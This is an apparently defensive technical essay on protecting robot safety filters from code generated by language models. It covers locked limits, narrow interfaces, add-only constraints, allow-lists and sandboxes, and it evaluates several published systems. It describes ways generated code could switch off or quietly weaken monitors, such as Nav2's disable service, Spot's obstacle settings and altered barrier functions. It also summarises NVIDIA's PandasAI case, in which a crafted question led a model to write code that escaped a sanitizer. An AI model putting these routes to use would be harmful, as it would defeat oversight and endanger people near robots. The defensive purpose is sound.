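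Industrial robot arms are a useful model because they keep safety settings apart from the robot's program. On arms from Universal Robots, for example, a password protects the safety configuration, though it gives little protection if it is in a setup script that the coding agent can read. The control screen also displays a checksum of the configuration, which an engineer can compare with the one recorded when the installation passed its risk assessment. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety.

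A person who approves a change needs to see its consequences as well as the new value. It is much easier to approve "α: 1 → 4" by mistake than "braking needed: 8 m/s²; braking available: 2 m/s²". The signature should cover the exact values the person approved, and an approval given under old limits should lapse when the limits change.

Even an update that tightens a limit can cause trouble if it arrives while the robot is moving. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on safety for language-model agents, lists this kind of update as an open problem. Suppose the wall robot is 0.9 m from the wall when an approved update raises the margin from 0.5 m to 1.0 m. Then h drops from 0.4 to −0.1, which puts the robot outside the safe set although its position hasn't changed.

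The simplest solution is to accept updates only when the robot is standing still and already outside the new margin. Otherwise the filter can phase in the change. If the margin m grows at rate r, the speed limit becomes

v ≤ α(d − m) − r.

Increasing the margin by 0.1 m per second therefore lowers the speed limit by 0.1 m/s at once, in addition to the gradual reduction as the margin grows. At 1.5 m from the wall, the limit would initially drop from 1.0 m/s to 0.9 m/s.

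### The dynamics model

Suppose the wall robot carries a heavy load across a wet floor and can brake at only 0.8 m/s², while the filter's model still uses 2 m/s². With α = 1, the filter starts slowing the robot 2.5 m from the wall, as before. Stopping from 2.0 m/s now takes 2.0²/(2 × 0.8) = 2.5 m, so the robot reaches the wall even though nobody has changed a setting.

Generated code could create the same mismatch by editing the model. If the constraint layer calculates α from the braking limit, raising that limit from 2 to 8 m/s² gives α = 4. The filter would then brake as late as if someone had changed α directly, and the consistency check would still pass because α matches the model. The braking limit therefore needs the same locks as the margin, and someone has to compare it with the real robot.

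CoRAL lets a language model revise estimates of mass and friction. This is reasonable for a planner, where a wrong estimate mostly makes the robot worse at its task. The filter should keep its own model, which the planner cannot write to, based on the heaviest permitted load and the weakest expected brakes. A brake test at the start of a shift can check the model's braking limit. If the brakes are weaker than assumed, the software can safely lower the limit automatically while the robot is stopped, but raising it should require a person's approval.

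### Distance and speed measurements

When the distance estimate is 1 m too large, the filter uses 2.5 m instead of 1.5 m and permits 2.0 m/s. Its speed limit in m/s is then d + 0.5, where d is the true distance in metres. The robot slows down as it approaches the wall but hits it about 1.4 seconds later at 0.5 m/s, even though the filter's arithmetic is correct at every step.

Old data can cause an error this large even when the sensor works properly. At 2.0 m/s, a reading half a second old is off by a meter. Nav2, a navigation system for ROS 2, includes a Collision Monitor that slows or stops a robot when it detects an obstacle in a zone around it. An older copy of Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* describes a setting that corrects sensor data for the robot's movement since the reading. Turning it off speeds up the calculation, but the page advises against this on fast robots. The setting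 belongs in the trusted base, even though it can look like a performance option.

A sensor's mounting position matters in the same way. If a scanner sits half a meter behind the front bumper, its readings overstate the clearance ahead of the bumper by half a meter until the software subtracts the offset. ROS 2 nodes usually exchange such offsets as messages on a shared topic, and any node can publish there unless permissions prevent it. The filter is safer if it reads fixed offsets from its own signed file.

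Code with access to the sensor settings can also cut off the data entirely. According to a comment in GitHub's *Select the observation sources used with each polygon*, a discussion of the Collision Monitor, a parameter can disable each of the monitor's sensor sources at runtime. If a robot relied on one front scanner, disabling it could leave the monitor running with no data about what was ahead.

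Independent sensing means the filter gets its data through drivers and calculations that generated code can't modify. In the wall example, a vision error of 8 cm, the largest in Kumar's experiment, could shrink a 0.5 m margin to 0.42 m. A wider margin can cover errors of that size, but larger ones require a second measurement. If a camera gives 2.5 m and a laser scanner gives 1.5 m, the filter can use the smaller distance and permit 1.0 m/s, or stop the robot because the two disagree. Comparing the measurements adds little protection if both pass through the same generated code.

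The filter needs a separate rule for missing data. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot uses five depth cameras to avoid collisions, but the company's *How Spot Avoids Obstacles* warns of gaps in their coverage, especially at the rear corners. The front gaps end about 2 m from the robot. A filter that treats missing data as free space would let the robot move into these gaps at full speed.

### Switches that turn protection off

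Nav2 designed the Collision Monitor as an independent safety node below the rest of the navigation software. It takes the controller's velocity command and either passes it on, scales it down or stops the robot. This is a good position for a filter because all the planner's choices reach it as velocity commands. However, Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* documents a service that turns the monitor on and off at runtime. The service has a legitimate purpose, since a docked robot may start with the dock inside its stop zone and be unable to leave.

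The monitor also has an "enabled" parameter, which sets its initial state but can't be changed while the monitor runs. A designer who checked only the parameters might conclude that the monitor can't be turned off during operation, but the service can still turn it off. Task code should have no permission to call that service. A small, human-written docking routine can have permission, with a low speed limit and a timer that turns the monitor back on. Using a smaller stop zone during docking would be safer than turning the monitor off, because some protection would stay active.

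On Spot, obstacle avoidance is a setting in the same interface that moves the robot. According to Boston Dynamics' *release notes*, one field in the movement parameters controls whether the robot detects certain hazards and how strictly it navigates around them. In *robot command*, a third-party copy of Spot's interface definitions, the same group of parameters includes a speed limit, obstacle-avoidance settings and permission to move with degraded perception. LTH's *spot ros*, a guide from Lund University's engineering faculty, lists ROS services that set the obstacle parameters, set the speed limit and release the emergency stop. A program with full access to this interface could therefore weaken the protection as well as move the robot.

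A single parameter can both set a safety margin and disable the protection. In PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, setting the minimum distance to obstacles to a negative value turns collision prevention off. A range check on such a parameter needs a lower bound as well as an upper one.

Leaving protection switched on doesn't help if its margin is too small. In *How to change obstacle avoidance Cushion Distance function in Inrobot?*, Ishikawa (2023) described a factory where the application operating Spot kept the avoidance distance at its minimum, and the robot sometimes came extremely close to people. This is one customer's forum post, with no sign that generated code played a part.

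One way to lock such an interface is to put a separate process in front of it and give only that process the robot's login. The process accepts a destination from the generated code and fills in the speed and obstacle settings from locked values. *ROSClaw* (2026), a framework that connects language-model agents to ROS 2 robots, has a layer in this position. The layer validates actions and controls the emergency stop, and when it blocks an action, it returns the result so that the agent can plan again. The model still chooses the parameters of its commands, so on a robot like Spot, the layer would need to prevent it from choosing the obstacle settings. The layer checks only the commands that pass through it, so any other route to the robot must be closed.

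### The path to the motors

If task code can publish on the topic that the motor driver reads, the motors may carry out a 2.0 m/s command even though the filter sent 1.0 m/s. The driver should therefore accept commands only from the filter. ROS 2 permissions can enforce this if the filter's enclave is the only one allowed to publish on the motor topic and no generated code runs in that enclave. Wiring the motors only to the filter's own processor would give stronger protection.

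The driver should also stop the robot when commands from the filter stop arriving. Otherwise a crashed filter could leave the robot moving at its last commanded speed. This requirement can conflict with ordinary operation. According to the older copy of the Nav2 page, the Collision Monitor stops publishing its zero-velocity command after a timeout, one second by default, partly so that other systems can move the robot away from a near-collision. That helps a stuck robot, but it also lets commands reach the motors from another source. On a robot with generated code, recovery motions should pass through the filter too. In the wall example, the filter already commands a retreat when the robot is past the line.

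The code after the filter needs locking as well. A wheeled robot's driver divides the commanded speed by the wheel radius to find how fast the wheels should turn. If the stored radius is half the real one, the wheels turn twice as fast as they should, and the robot moves at 2.0 m/s when the filter outputs 1.0 m/s. In the wall example, this has the same effect as doubling α.

Wheel sensors would not reveal this error if the software used the same wrong radius to convert their readings into a speed, because it would calculate the commanded 1.0 m/s. An independent measurement, such as how fast a laser scanner's distance to the wall shrinks, would show the true speed.

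### What recent governance designs have tested

Several research groups have proposed a separate layer that checks what a language-model agent asks a robot to do. The most detailed results come from *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). In that design, the agent requests a skill, such as grasping an object, instead of commanding the robot directly. The layer checks whether the skill is permitted, then allows, modifies or denies the request, or refers it to a person. During the motion, a monitor checks for violations such as excess speed or a person nearby. If the layer fails, the robot stops by default.

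Qin and colleagues tested the layer in 1,000 randomized trials with a simulated arm on a mobile base. They compared it with simpler designs, including their own versions of two published systems, AutoRT and RoboGuard, that check requests only before execution.

| Design | Unauthorized requests stopped | Violations detected during motion | Unsafe motions that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
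| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| AutoRT-style and RoboGuard-style checks | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% |

The third column contains zeros because a system without a monitor can't detect anything during a motion. The 61.3% largely reflects the chosen settings. The simulated monitor detects a violation with a probability equal to its "sensitivity", which was 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the environment. These values average 0.6. When the researchers varied the sensitivity from 0 to 1, detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. The experiment therefore shows how the layer responds to a detector of given quality, but not how well real sensors would detect violations.

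It also shows that the trusted base should include the sensitivity and the environment profile. Each profile, such as relaxed simulation or a space shared with people, has its own rules and sensitivity. The monitor responds to a nearby person only when the sensitivity is above 0.7, and only the human-shared profile sets it that high. Across all profiles, the monitor detected only 24.8% of these events. Code that can switch a robot from the human-shared profile to the simulation profile could turn off the response to people without changing any individual limit.

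Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can bypass the layer, assuming the robot accepts commands only from the layer. They found no bypass in 240,000 logged decisions under their framework, which confirms that the simulation worked as designed. On a real robot, the assumption holds only if something enforces it, such as the topic permissions and motor wiring described above.

These checks need not slow the robot much. The checks before execution took less than a microsecond in the simulation. Qin and colleagues estimate that a ROS 2 service call would add 100 to 500 microseconds, while an arm's control loop usually repeats every 1 to 10 milliseconds. For faster loops, they recommend control barrier functions or hardware interlocks, so their layer complements a safety filter near the motors.

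Other designs also put the rules outside the agent's code. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) lets developers install new skills on a robot, while a separate runtime controls what each skill may do. Each skill declares the permissions it needs, but declaring them does not grant them. In 1,800 simulated permission checks, the runtime blocked every invalid request, including requests for a forbidden knife and for skills that did not exist. The researchers point out that this result follows from the rules themselves, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements them correctly.

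*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* describes SafeGate, which accepts or rejects instructions before they become robot code. It turns accepted instructions into a contract with conditions that must always hold, conditions for starting a step and conditions for aborting. Z3, an automatic logic solver, checks the constraints. In tests that included 230 benchmark tasks, SafeGate significantly reduced acceptance of defective commands. But the contract depends partly on the instruction, which may come from an attacker, so the contract should be able to add restrictions for a task but not loosen the robot's fixed limits.

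A person should approve any rule update that gives the robot more freedom. Qin and colleagues suggest refining policies with data from past operation, including legitimate requests that the constraint layer wrongly rejected. If software made these changes by itself, a search that repeatedly pressed against a limit could produce a record that seemed to justify loosening it.

None of the reported results measures whether generated code could change the rules, the environment profile or the monitor's sensitivity. A direct test would run the code with the permissions it has in normal operation, then compare all three with the approved copies.

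## How narrow can the interface be while the model stays useful?

The locks on limits, models and measurements matter less if generated code can't reach what they protect. One way to keep the code out is to narrow the interface, the form in which the robot's software accepts the model's output. If the interface accepts a whole program, that program can use any route its permissions allow. Accepting only two numbers closes almost all of these routes, but the model can then do little more than adjust a routine that a person wrote.

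### One task in four forms

Suppose the robot from the wall example faces a table instead. Its filter, 0.5 m margin and top speed of 2.0 m/s are unchanged. A user asks it to "approach the table quickly", which here means stopping 0.6 m away.

With the freest interface, the model writes an arbitrary program:

```
while distance_to("table") > 0.6:
    drive(speed=2.0)
drive(speed=0)
```

The model could also have the robot look for the table, retry after a failure or use a new vision routine. The interface does not block any route to the constraint layer, so permissions and locks must provide all the protection.

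A side-effect-free function is narrower. It returns a value and changes nothing else:

```
def cost(state):
    return abs(state.table_distance - 0.6)
```

The planner adds up this cost over each candidate motion, so a motion that closes the gap sooner scores better. The function gets a copy of the state, so overwriting it changes nothing outside the function. The model can write any formula over the quantities the function receives, but its code can't send messages, edit files, change parameters or remember anything between calls. Ordinary Python doesn't enforce these limits, so the function needs a restricted language or a process without those permissions.

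Narrower still is a combination of prewritten terms:

```
distance_to("table", target=0.6, weight=5)
forward_speed(target=2.0, weight=1)
```

A person wrote both terms, and the model chooses which to use and sets their targets and weights. If the robot's software reads these lines as data, no generated code runs. But the model can't specify anything that has no term. The terms fit even this simple task badly, because the second keeps rewarding 2.0 m/s after the robot has arrived.

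With the narrowest interface, the model supplies numbers within fixed ranges:

```
stop_distance = 0.6    # allowed: 0.5 to 3.0 m
max_speed = 2.0        # allowed: 0 to 2.0 m/s
```

The model can turn "quickly" into 2.0 and "gently" into 0.4, but a human-written approach routine handles everything else, so the model can't make the robot circle the table.

| Interface | What the model can express | Routes that disappear | What still needs checking |
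|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary program | Anything the robot's software can do | None | Everything within the program's permissions |
| Side-effect-free function of copied state | Any formula over the listed quantities | Files, messages, services, parameters and shared data | The returned value, running time and memory use |
| Combination of prewritten terms | Any mix of the available goals | The same, and generated code itself | The choice of terms, targets and weights |
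| Numbers within fixed ranges | Settings of an existing routine | The same, and new combinations of goals | The numbers, alone and together |

The program's extra freedom saves no time over the two numbers on this task, because the filter's speed limit alone makes the trip from 2.5 m away to 0.6 m take about 3 seconds.

### Checking the values that come back

The three narrower interfaces each pass a value, such as a cost, a weight or a speed, to human-written code. Before using it, that code should check that the value has the right type, is finite, is in range and arrived on time.

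A speed should be a single number, not text or a list. Python treats True as 1, so a loose type check could turn a yes-or-no answer into 1 m/s. A range check catches wrong units, such as 200 from a model that gave the speed in centimeters per second. Weights need a lower bound of zero, because a negative weight turns a penalty into a reward and would send the robot away from the table. They also need an upper bound, because infinity passes a check that only requires a number to be at least zero.

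Not-a-number is harder to catch. Computers use this value for undefined results, such as zero divided by zero. Suppose a generated function computes the direction to a target by dividing the remaining displacement by the remaining distance. When the robot arrives, both are zero, and NumPy returns not-a-number.

By the standard rules of computer arithmetic, not-a-number is neither greater than, less than nor equal to any number, so every such comparison is false. The result of a range check then depends on how the programmer wrote it:

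```
if speed > 2.0:
    reject()      # not-a-number gets through

if not (0 <= speed <= 2.0):
    reject()      # not-a-number is rejected
```

The first version accepts the value because no check shows that it is bad, whereas the second fails closed because it accepts only values that pass a check. An explicit test for finite values is clearer still, and it should come before the range check.

The same mistake can occur inside a safety filter. At 1.5 m from the table, a filter that replaces the requested speed only if it exceeds 1.0 m/s would pass not-a-number to the motor driver. Clamping with Python's `min` can also go wrong. When x is not-a-number, `min(2.0, x)` returns 2.0, so an undefined speed becomes full speed, while `min(x, 2.0)` returns not-a-number.

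One bad value can also invalidate a whole plan. Planners like CoRAL's weight candidate motions by their scores, so if one of 500 scores is not-a-number, the sum of the weights and the resulting command are too. The planner has to check every score, not just the final command.

The time limit depends on how often the planner calls the function. If the planner scores 500 motions of 20 steps each, ten times a second, it makes 100,000 calls a second, so each can take at most 10 microseconds. A function that runs too long delays every later command, so a timer outside the function should stop it. After any failed check, the planner can briefly keep using its last valid plan, but the robot should stop if no new valid plan arrives.

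### What a fixed menu costs

An early system built on prewritten terms gives some idea of how much a model can do with them. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used a reward of the form

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)),

where s is the robot's state and a its action. Each residual rᵢ measures how far the robot is from one goal, and ψᵢ holds the goal's parameters. The function nᵢ turns the residual into a penalty that is smallest when the residual is zero, and wᵢ is a non-negative weight. To make a four-legged robot raise its body to 0.5 m, for example, the residual is the current height minus 0.5 m.

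The system's reward translator uses GPT-4 twice, first to fill in a template that describes the motion and then to turn the description into calls to prewritten functions. Its motion controller uses model predictive control to find actions that score well. GPT-4 never chooses a motor command, and the controller works out details such as where each foot should go.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine with a four-legged robot and eight with an arm and a five-fingered hand. It reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline based on Code as Policies, in which the model writes a program that calls ready-made movement skills. Without the template, the model often rewarded an open drawer but left out the reward for moving the hand to the handle.

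This result supports having the model state goals and an optimizer find the motion, but it doesn't show that narrow interfaces beat broad ones in general. The baseline's programs could use loops and conditions, but they had only three movement skills for each robot. For the four-legged robot, these were turning to face a direction, walking at a given speed and setting joint angles. The baseline did well when a task matched one of its skills and failed when a task needed a new low-level movement.

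Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the prewritten terms make the system more stable but less flexible and don't support rewards that change over time. On a real arm, the optimizer found movements too fast for the hardware, so the researchers added a penalty for fast movement, which is only a soft constraint.

The system is also less narrow than its formula suggests. The model writes Python, and only the prompt limits that code to the listed functions and NumPy. This limit would be easy to enforce, because the sample programs are little more than lists of function names and constants. A small parser could read these lists as data and reject everything else. It would need to accept angles in degrees, since the samples use NumPy to convert them.

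*Eureka* tested the same method against free-form reward functions on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and got the opposite ranking. Both methods used GPT-4. The researchers wrote new templates and terms for the Language to Rewards baseline, taking the terms from the original human-written rewards where they could, which gave the baseline an advantage. The baseline did about as well as free-form rewards on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but fell far behind on tasks that involved many joints. Free-form rewards beat the human-written ones on 83% of the tasks.

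The baseline failed, for example, when a humanoid was told to run as fast as possible. The model set a torso height of 1.1 m, a speed of 3.6 m/s and a heading. The speed term was largest at exactly 3.6 m/s, so it penalized the robot for running any faster. The resulting policy scored 0.0 on a scale where 0 matches training on the bare task score and 1 matches the human-written reward. The baseline also did poorly on a task where two hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The model listed six pairs of points that should be close together, and the policy succeeded 7% of the time.

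Some of the gap comes from the design of the comparison:

| | Yu and colleagues' test | *Eureka*'s test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 17, with two robots | 29, with ten kinds of robot |
| Alternative to prewritten terms | Programs that call a few movement skills | Free-form reward functions |
| How the robot finds its motion | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
| Weights of the terms | Defaults chosen to balance the terms | All equal |
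| Reward candidates per run | One response at a time, ten per task | 16 for prewritten terms; five rounds of 16 for free-form code |
| Result for prewritten terms | 90% of tasks, against 50% | Similar on simple tasks, far behind on complex ones |

Free-form code was already ahead after its first round, when both methods had tried 16 candidates, so the larger search doesn't fully explain its lead. But the equal weights and the change of optimizer may have hurt the prewritten terms. The researchers call the comparison difficult because its result depends on how much human effort goes into the templates. The comparison is good evidence that a quickly built menu of terms is too small for complex hand movements, but weaker evidence about a menu that engineers have refined for one robot.

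Neither test compared arbitrary programs with side-effect-free functions, the comparison that matters more for the constraint layer. Eureka's results are encouraging because the compiled reward functions in its main experiments were already close to side-effect-free, and copying their inputs would not have changed the formulas the model could write. For reward and cost code, then, restricting the model to side-effect-free functions may provide most of the protection with little loss of performance, while the larger loss comes from replacing free formulas with a fixed menu.

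In another Eureka experiment, starting the search from a human-written reward produced rewards that beat both the original and the search's usual result on all the tasks tested, even when the human-written reward was poor. Eureka suggests that people are good at picking out the relevant quantities but worse at combining them. If so, engineers could choose which measurements to copy into the function and let the model write the formula.

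### When the model also writes limits

Some tasks need limits as well as goals. In *NARRATE* (Ismail, Arbues and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 writes both as mathematical expressions for a model predictive controller. For "move on top of the blue cube avoiding collisions with red and green cubes", GPT-4 wrote a cost for the distance to a point above the blue cube and two hard constraints on the distance to the red and green cubes.

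They ran each of six tasks 50 times in simulation, with and without the model's constraints, and compared the results with Code as Policies:

| Task | Success: Code as Policies | Success: goals only | Success: goals and constraints | Failed through collision: goals only | Failed through collision: goals and constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack four cubes | 98% | 50% | 92% | 48% | 2% |
| Arrange cubes in an L | 10% | 24% | 58% | 66% | 12% |
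| Build a pyramid | 16% | 32% | 76% | 58% | 2% |
| Clean a pan | 22% | 64% | 62% | 10% | 4% |
| Move a wet sponge with two arms | 4% | 64% | 68% | 18% | 16% |
| Cook a steak with two arms | 0% | 0% | 30% | 50% | 30% |

The constraints greatly reduced collisions in the cube tasks. They also made the steak task possible, because two arms can carry a pan by its handles only if the distance between the grippers stays constant. The narrower output also helped avoid code errors, which ended as many as 32% of the Code as Policies runs on a task but none of NARRATE's. As with Yu and colleagues' baseline, the Code as Policies programs depended on ready-made movements, so the gap reflects those movements as well as the interface.

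A constraint that usually helps can still be wrong. In the cube example, the model's limit keeps the gripper's center at least half a cube's width from the center of another cube. That limit is too small if the gripper is holding a cube of the same size, because the two cubes touch when their centers are a full width apart. Ismail and colleagues note that nothing verifies the model's constraints, so the system can't guarantee safe execution.

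The controller adds two fixed limits to whatever the model writes, one that keeps the gripper above the table and one that caps its speed. When a user asked for twice the speed, the model changed the objective, but the fixed speed limit stayed in place.

### The add-only rule

This arrangement follows a general rule. Let F be the set of commands that the fixed limits permit in the current state, and let M be the set that the model's limits permit. If the filter accepts only commands in both sets, the permitted set is

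P = F ∩ M.

The model can add restrictions but cannot loosen the fixed ones, because every command in P is also in F, whatever the model writes. It can make P smaller by tightening M, but even if M contains every possible command, P equals F.

At 1.5 m from the table, the fixed speed limit is 1.0 m/s. If the model adds a limit of 0.3 m/s, the robot may move at up to 0.3 m/s. If the model adds a limit of 5 m/s by mistake, the 1.0 m/s limit still applies.

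The rule can also apply to safe states. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, used it in a filter for mobile robots that accepts spoken-style instructions such as "don't go under the standing desk". GPT-4o fills in a template with five fields: the type of limit, the object, a buffer distance, a top speed and a top turning speed. Other software locates the object and calculates a safety margin for the new limit. The filter then uses

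l(x) = min(l_model(x), l_fixed(x)),

where l_fixed is the margin to ordinary obstacles. The smaller margin is positive only if both are, so a negative buffer distance or a misidentified object can't cancel the protection against collisions.

The minimum of the model's margin and the fixed margin has to be the outermost operation. For vague requests such as "be extra careful near stairs", Feng and colleagues use the larger of two margins, which lets the robot either stay away from the stairs or move slowly near them. Taking the larger margin is safe within the model's part of the formula. If the formula also took the larger of the model's margin and the fixed one, a loose limit from the model would override the fixed limit.

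The rule protects only what is in F. Suppose a nurse asks for quiet around a patient's bed, and the model adds a speed limit of 0.3 m/s there. If the model later raises the limit to 0.9 m/s, it loosens a limit the nurse was relying on without changing F. A user's limit that must last should move into the fixed set, where removing it requires a person's approval. The model must also be unable to change the code that combines the sets or the measurements that F depends on.

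### When the model defines safety itself

The protection is weaker if the model's safe set replaces the fixed one. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* by Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), a language model turns a driver's instructions into a safe set for a lane-keeping controller. It also supplies the starting estimate of the road's friction and the rule for updating that estimate. The controller keeps the probability of staying in the safe set above a chosen threshold.

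The researchers tested this on simulated icy roads while the user wrongly insisted that the road was dry. The models' average starting estimates of friction were between 0.82 and 0.90 in the first run, but the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. Measurements brought the estimate down to about 0.35, and the car stayed safe in 94% to 100% of runs, depending on the language model. Good measurements can therefore correct a wrong belief about the road, but not a safe set that is too large, because the controller would keep the car inside the wrong boundary. Intersecting the model's lane limit with a fixed one would prevent that.

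Wang and colleagues do avoid another risk by having the model describe the safe set without writing the barrier function. They consider generated barrier functions unreliable, because many functions can describe the same safe set and still make the robot behave very differently. The table example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the model replaces h = d − 0.5 with

h = (d − 0.5)^p,

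where p is positive. Outside the margin, h is still positive, and at 0.5 m it is still zero. But the filter's condition dh/dt ≥ −αh now becomes

v ≤ (α/p)(d − 0.5).

Setting p = 3 cuts the robot's speed limit to a third of the original, while p = 1/4 quadruples it. Quadrupling the limit has the same effect as raising α from 1 to 4, but the safe set and α look unchanged, so a consistency check between α and the brakes would miss it. It is safer to have the model propose a minimum distance and have human-written code build the barrier function from it.

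A learned filter can hide the definition of safety further. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* by Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), a neural network takes the text of a limit and camera images as input and estimates whether a proposed action would break the limit. If it would, a second network helps find a safer action. In experiments, the filter reduced violations and transferred to some extent to limits that the networks hadn't seen in training. This approach covers requests that no template anticipates, but rewording a limit can change the network's estimate in ways that are hard to inspect. Such a filter is better used to add restrictions on top of a fixed filter than to replace it.

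### Limits that leave no permitted command

The add-only rule prevents the model from loosening the fixed limits, but it can also prevent the robot from finishing its task. Suppose the model turns "approach the table quickly" into a hard constraint that the robot must move at 0.5 m/s or more. The fixed speed limit is d − 0.5 m/s, where d is the distance to the table in meters, so it falls below 0.5 m/s once the robot is less than 1 m away. No speed then satisfies both constraints, and the robot can't reach its goal 0.6 m from the table without violating one. The filter must either drop the model's constraint or stop the robot, and it must never relax the fixed limit.

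Limits can also block a task without contradicting each other. Feng and colleagues tested a robot in ten simulated runs with limits added through requests such as "be extra careful near stairs" and a warning that fruit could fall from trees. The robot obeyed the added limits in every run but reached its goal in only six. In two of the four failures, the perception software had marked too large an area as forbidden. In the other two, the filter kept overriding the planner although a safe path existed. Ten runs is a small sample, but a user whose robot often freezes may well switch the added limits off.

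A narrow interface can prevent the simplest conflicts. The five-field template has a top speed but no minimum speed, so the model can't write the contradictory version of "quickly". More generally, the software could accept a new limit only if standing still would satisfy it. Then a robot that can stop at once always has a permitted command while it is outside the fixed margin. A heavy robot needs room to brake, so its software would also have to check that it can slow down before a new limit takes effect.

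Once the robot has crossed the fixed margin, it has to back away rather than stand still. If the model has marked the rug behind the robot as forbidden, backing away would break the model's limit. The fixed limit should take priority, even if the robot has to drive over the rug.

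## What do code checks, sandboxes and separate processors each stop?

When a task requires the model to write a whole program instead of calling a narrow interface, the constraint layer depends on the barriers around the generated code. The weakest barrier inspects the program's text, and the strongest runs the safety filter on hardware the program can't reach. Stronger barriers take more engineering, but some use less time in the control loop than weaker ones.

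### Checking the text before it runs

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a baseline in several of the comparisons above, used an early static check, which inspects a program's text before the program runs. The check looks for import statements, names that begin with two underscores, and calls to `exec` or `eval`, the Python functions that run text as code. If it finds none, the system passes the program to `exec`, along with a table of the routines the program may call.

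The check runs before the robot moves, so it adds no time to the control loop. It stops, for example, a program that needlessly loads a networking library. But a program that passes runs in the same process as the code that started it, and it can use anything it can reach through the table. The generated programs use NumPy for arithmetic, and NumPy also has functions that write files. If NumPy is already in the table, a program can call them without an import statement. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* identifies this combination of generated Python and ready-made libraries as an opening for code injection, in which an attacker gets the system to run code they chose.

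Liang and colleagues' check is a deny-list, which forbids specific code and permits everything else. Deny-lists work poorly in a general-purpose language because a program can express the same operation in many ways. It can give a forbidden function a second name, build it at run time, or call a permitted library routine that performs the forbidden operation internally. To catch every case, the checker would have to predict what each expression will evaluate to, and a classic result in computer science shows that no checker can do this for every program.

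An allow-list specifies what a program may contain and rejects everything else, including unfamiliar code. The program that drove the robot to the table needs only a loop, a comparison, a few numbers and the functions `distance_to` and `drive`. If the allow-list contains only these elements, the program can't call a new function added by a library update.

The protection an allow-list gives still depends on what the listed functions do. Suppose the site's engineer has set the margin to 0.5 m, the default is 0.3 m, and the list includes a routine that restores the robot's default settings. A program made up entirely of permitted calls could then lower the margin. Whoever writes the list has to examine each listed function and any functions called by it in turn.

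Checking code against either kind of list doesn't show how long it will run. One of Liang and colleagues' sample programs moves the robot sideways until it detects an apple. The program is correct, but if there is no apple, it never ends. A ban on loops would rule out many useful programs, so the outside timer is still necessary. A trial run in simulation can also find problems that a text check misses, and *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a system that combines the two in a trapped-ion laboratory.

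### Running only a permitted subset

Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, built a more thorough allow-list at the bank Capital One. Their system parses a program into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its statements and expressions, and compares the tree with a configured list of permitted grammar, functions and packages. It then runs a rewritten version of the program one statement at a time, with further checks during execution and time limits on calls to outside tools. These further checks can examine the function that the program is about to call, even if the program's text did not make clear which function that was.

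Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 634 short Python programs. Of these, 164 were safe solutions to exercises from HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. For the other 470, a language model inserted a known weakness into a solution, such as an endless loop or access to a protected file, and people removed the faulty samples. STELP blocked all 470 unsafe programs and allowed 98.1% of the safe ones. Meta's CodeShield, which searches for known bad patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

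The comparison supports allow-lists, since most of STELP's blocks came from function calls or imports that were not on its list. But the researchers built that list from the permissions that the benchmark's safe programs needed, then tuned it slightly, so the 98.1% doesn't predict how many useful robot programs would pass. Nobody wrote the unsafe programs to get around STELP, so the perfect block rate is good evidence that it stops mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a search or an attacker. The overall time limit, not the inspection of the program, caught deadlocks and some of the endless loops.

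When STELP blocks a program, another language model explains the problem to the model that wrote it. With this feedback, the model repaired 90.2% of the programs in fewer than two retries. The explanations help in ordinary development, but a search for high-scoring controllers would also receive them, and they could lead it toward whatever STELP fails to block.

STELP can also stop a program partway through. In one of the researchers' examples, two permitted tool calls run before the program reaches a forbidden line. That might be acceptable in an office application, but a robot arm may be holding a hot pan when its program stops. A robot therefore also needs a safe way to end its motion when the program stops.

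Compared with ordinary Python, STELP added a median of 0.19 ms to a program's running time, a mean of 4.93 ms and a maximum of 520 ms. That matters little for a program that picks a destination every few seconds. But even a single variable assignment took 0.049 ms longer, and the planner in the previous section had only 0.010 ms for each call to a cost function. For code that runs that often, it is more practical to inspect the program once and rely on isolation while it runs.

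### Why cleaning the code was not enough

Some systems try to make a program safe by removing or blocking dangerous operations, then run it inside the main application. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how this failed in PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it. PandasAI restricted which libraries the generated code could use, but NVIDIA's security testers found that the code could reach forbidden functions through other libraries that a permitted library had loaded. A carefully worded question made the language model write such code, which then ran commands on the host computer.

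Such gaps are hard to close one at a time. NVIDIA reported the problem in June 2024, and the library's maintainers released the first fixes in July. In November, they confirmed that the fixes stopped the original demonstration, but five days later NVIDIA sent them a new one that worked despite them. The maintainers have since added a check by a language model, which NVIDIA considers open to the same kind of bypass, and an extension that runs the code in a container.

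NVIDIA advises sanitizing the code as an extra defense but relying on a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, processes, devices and resources a program can use. The case involved a data-analysis tool, but the weakness comes from using Python and a shared process, as many robot systems also do.

### Sandboxes, from interpreters to virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the generated code still shares with the filter.

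| Sandbox | What separates the code | What it still shares with a filter on the same computer |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | The interpreter offers only listed operations | The process and its memory |
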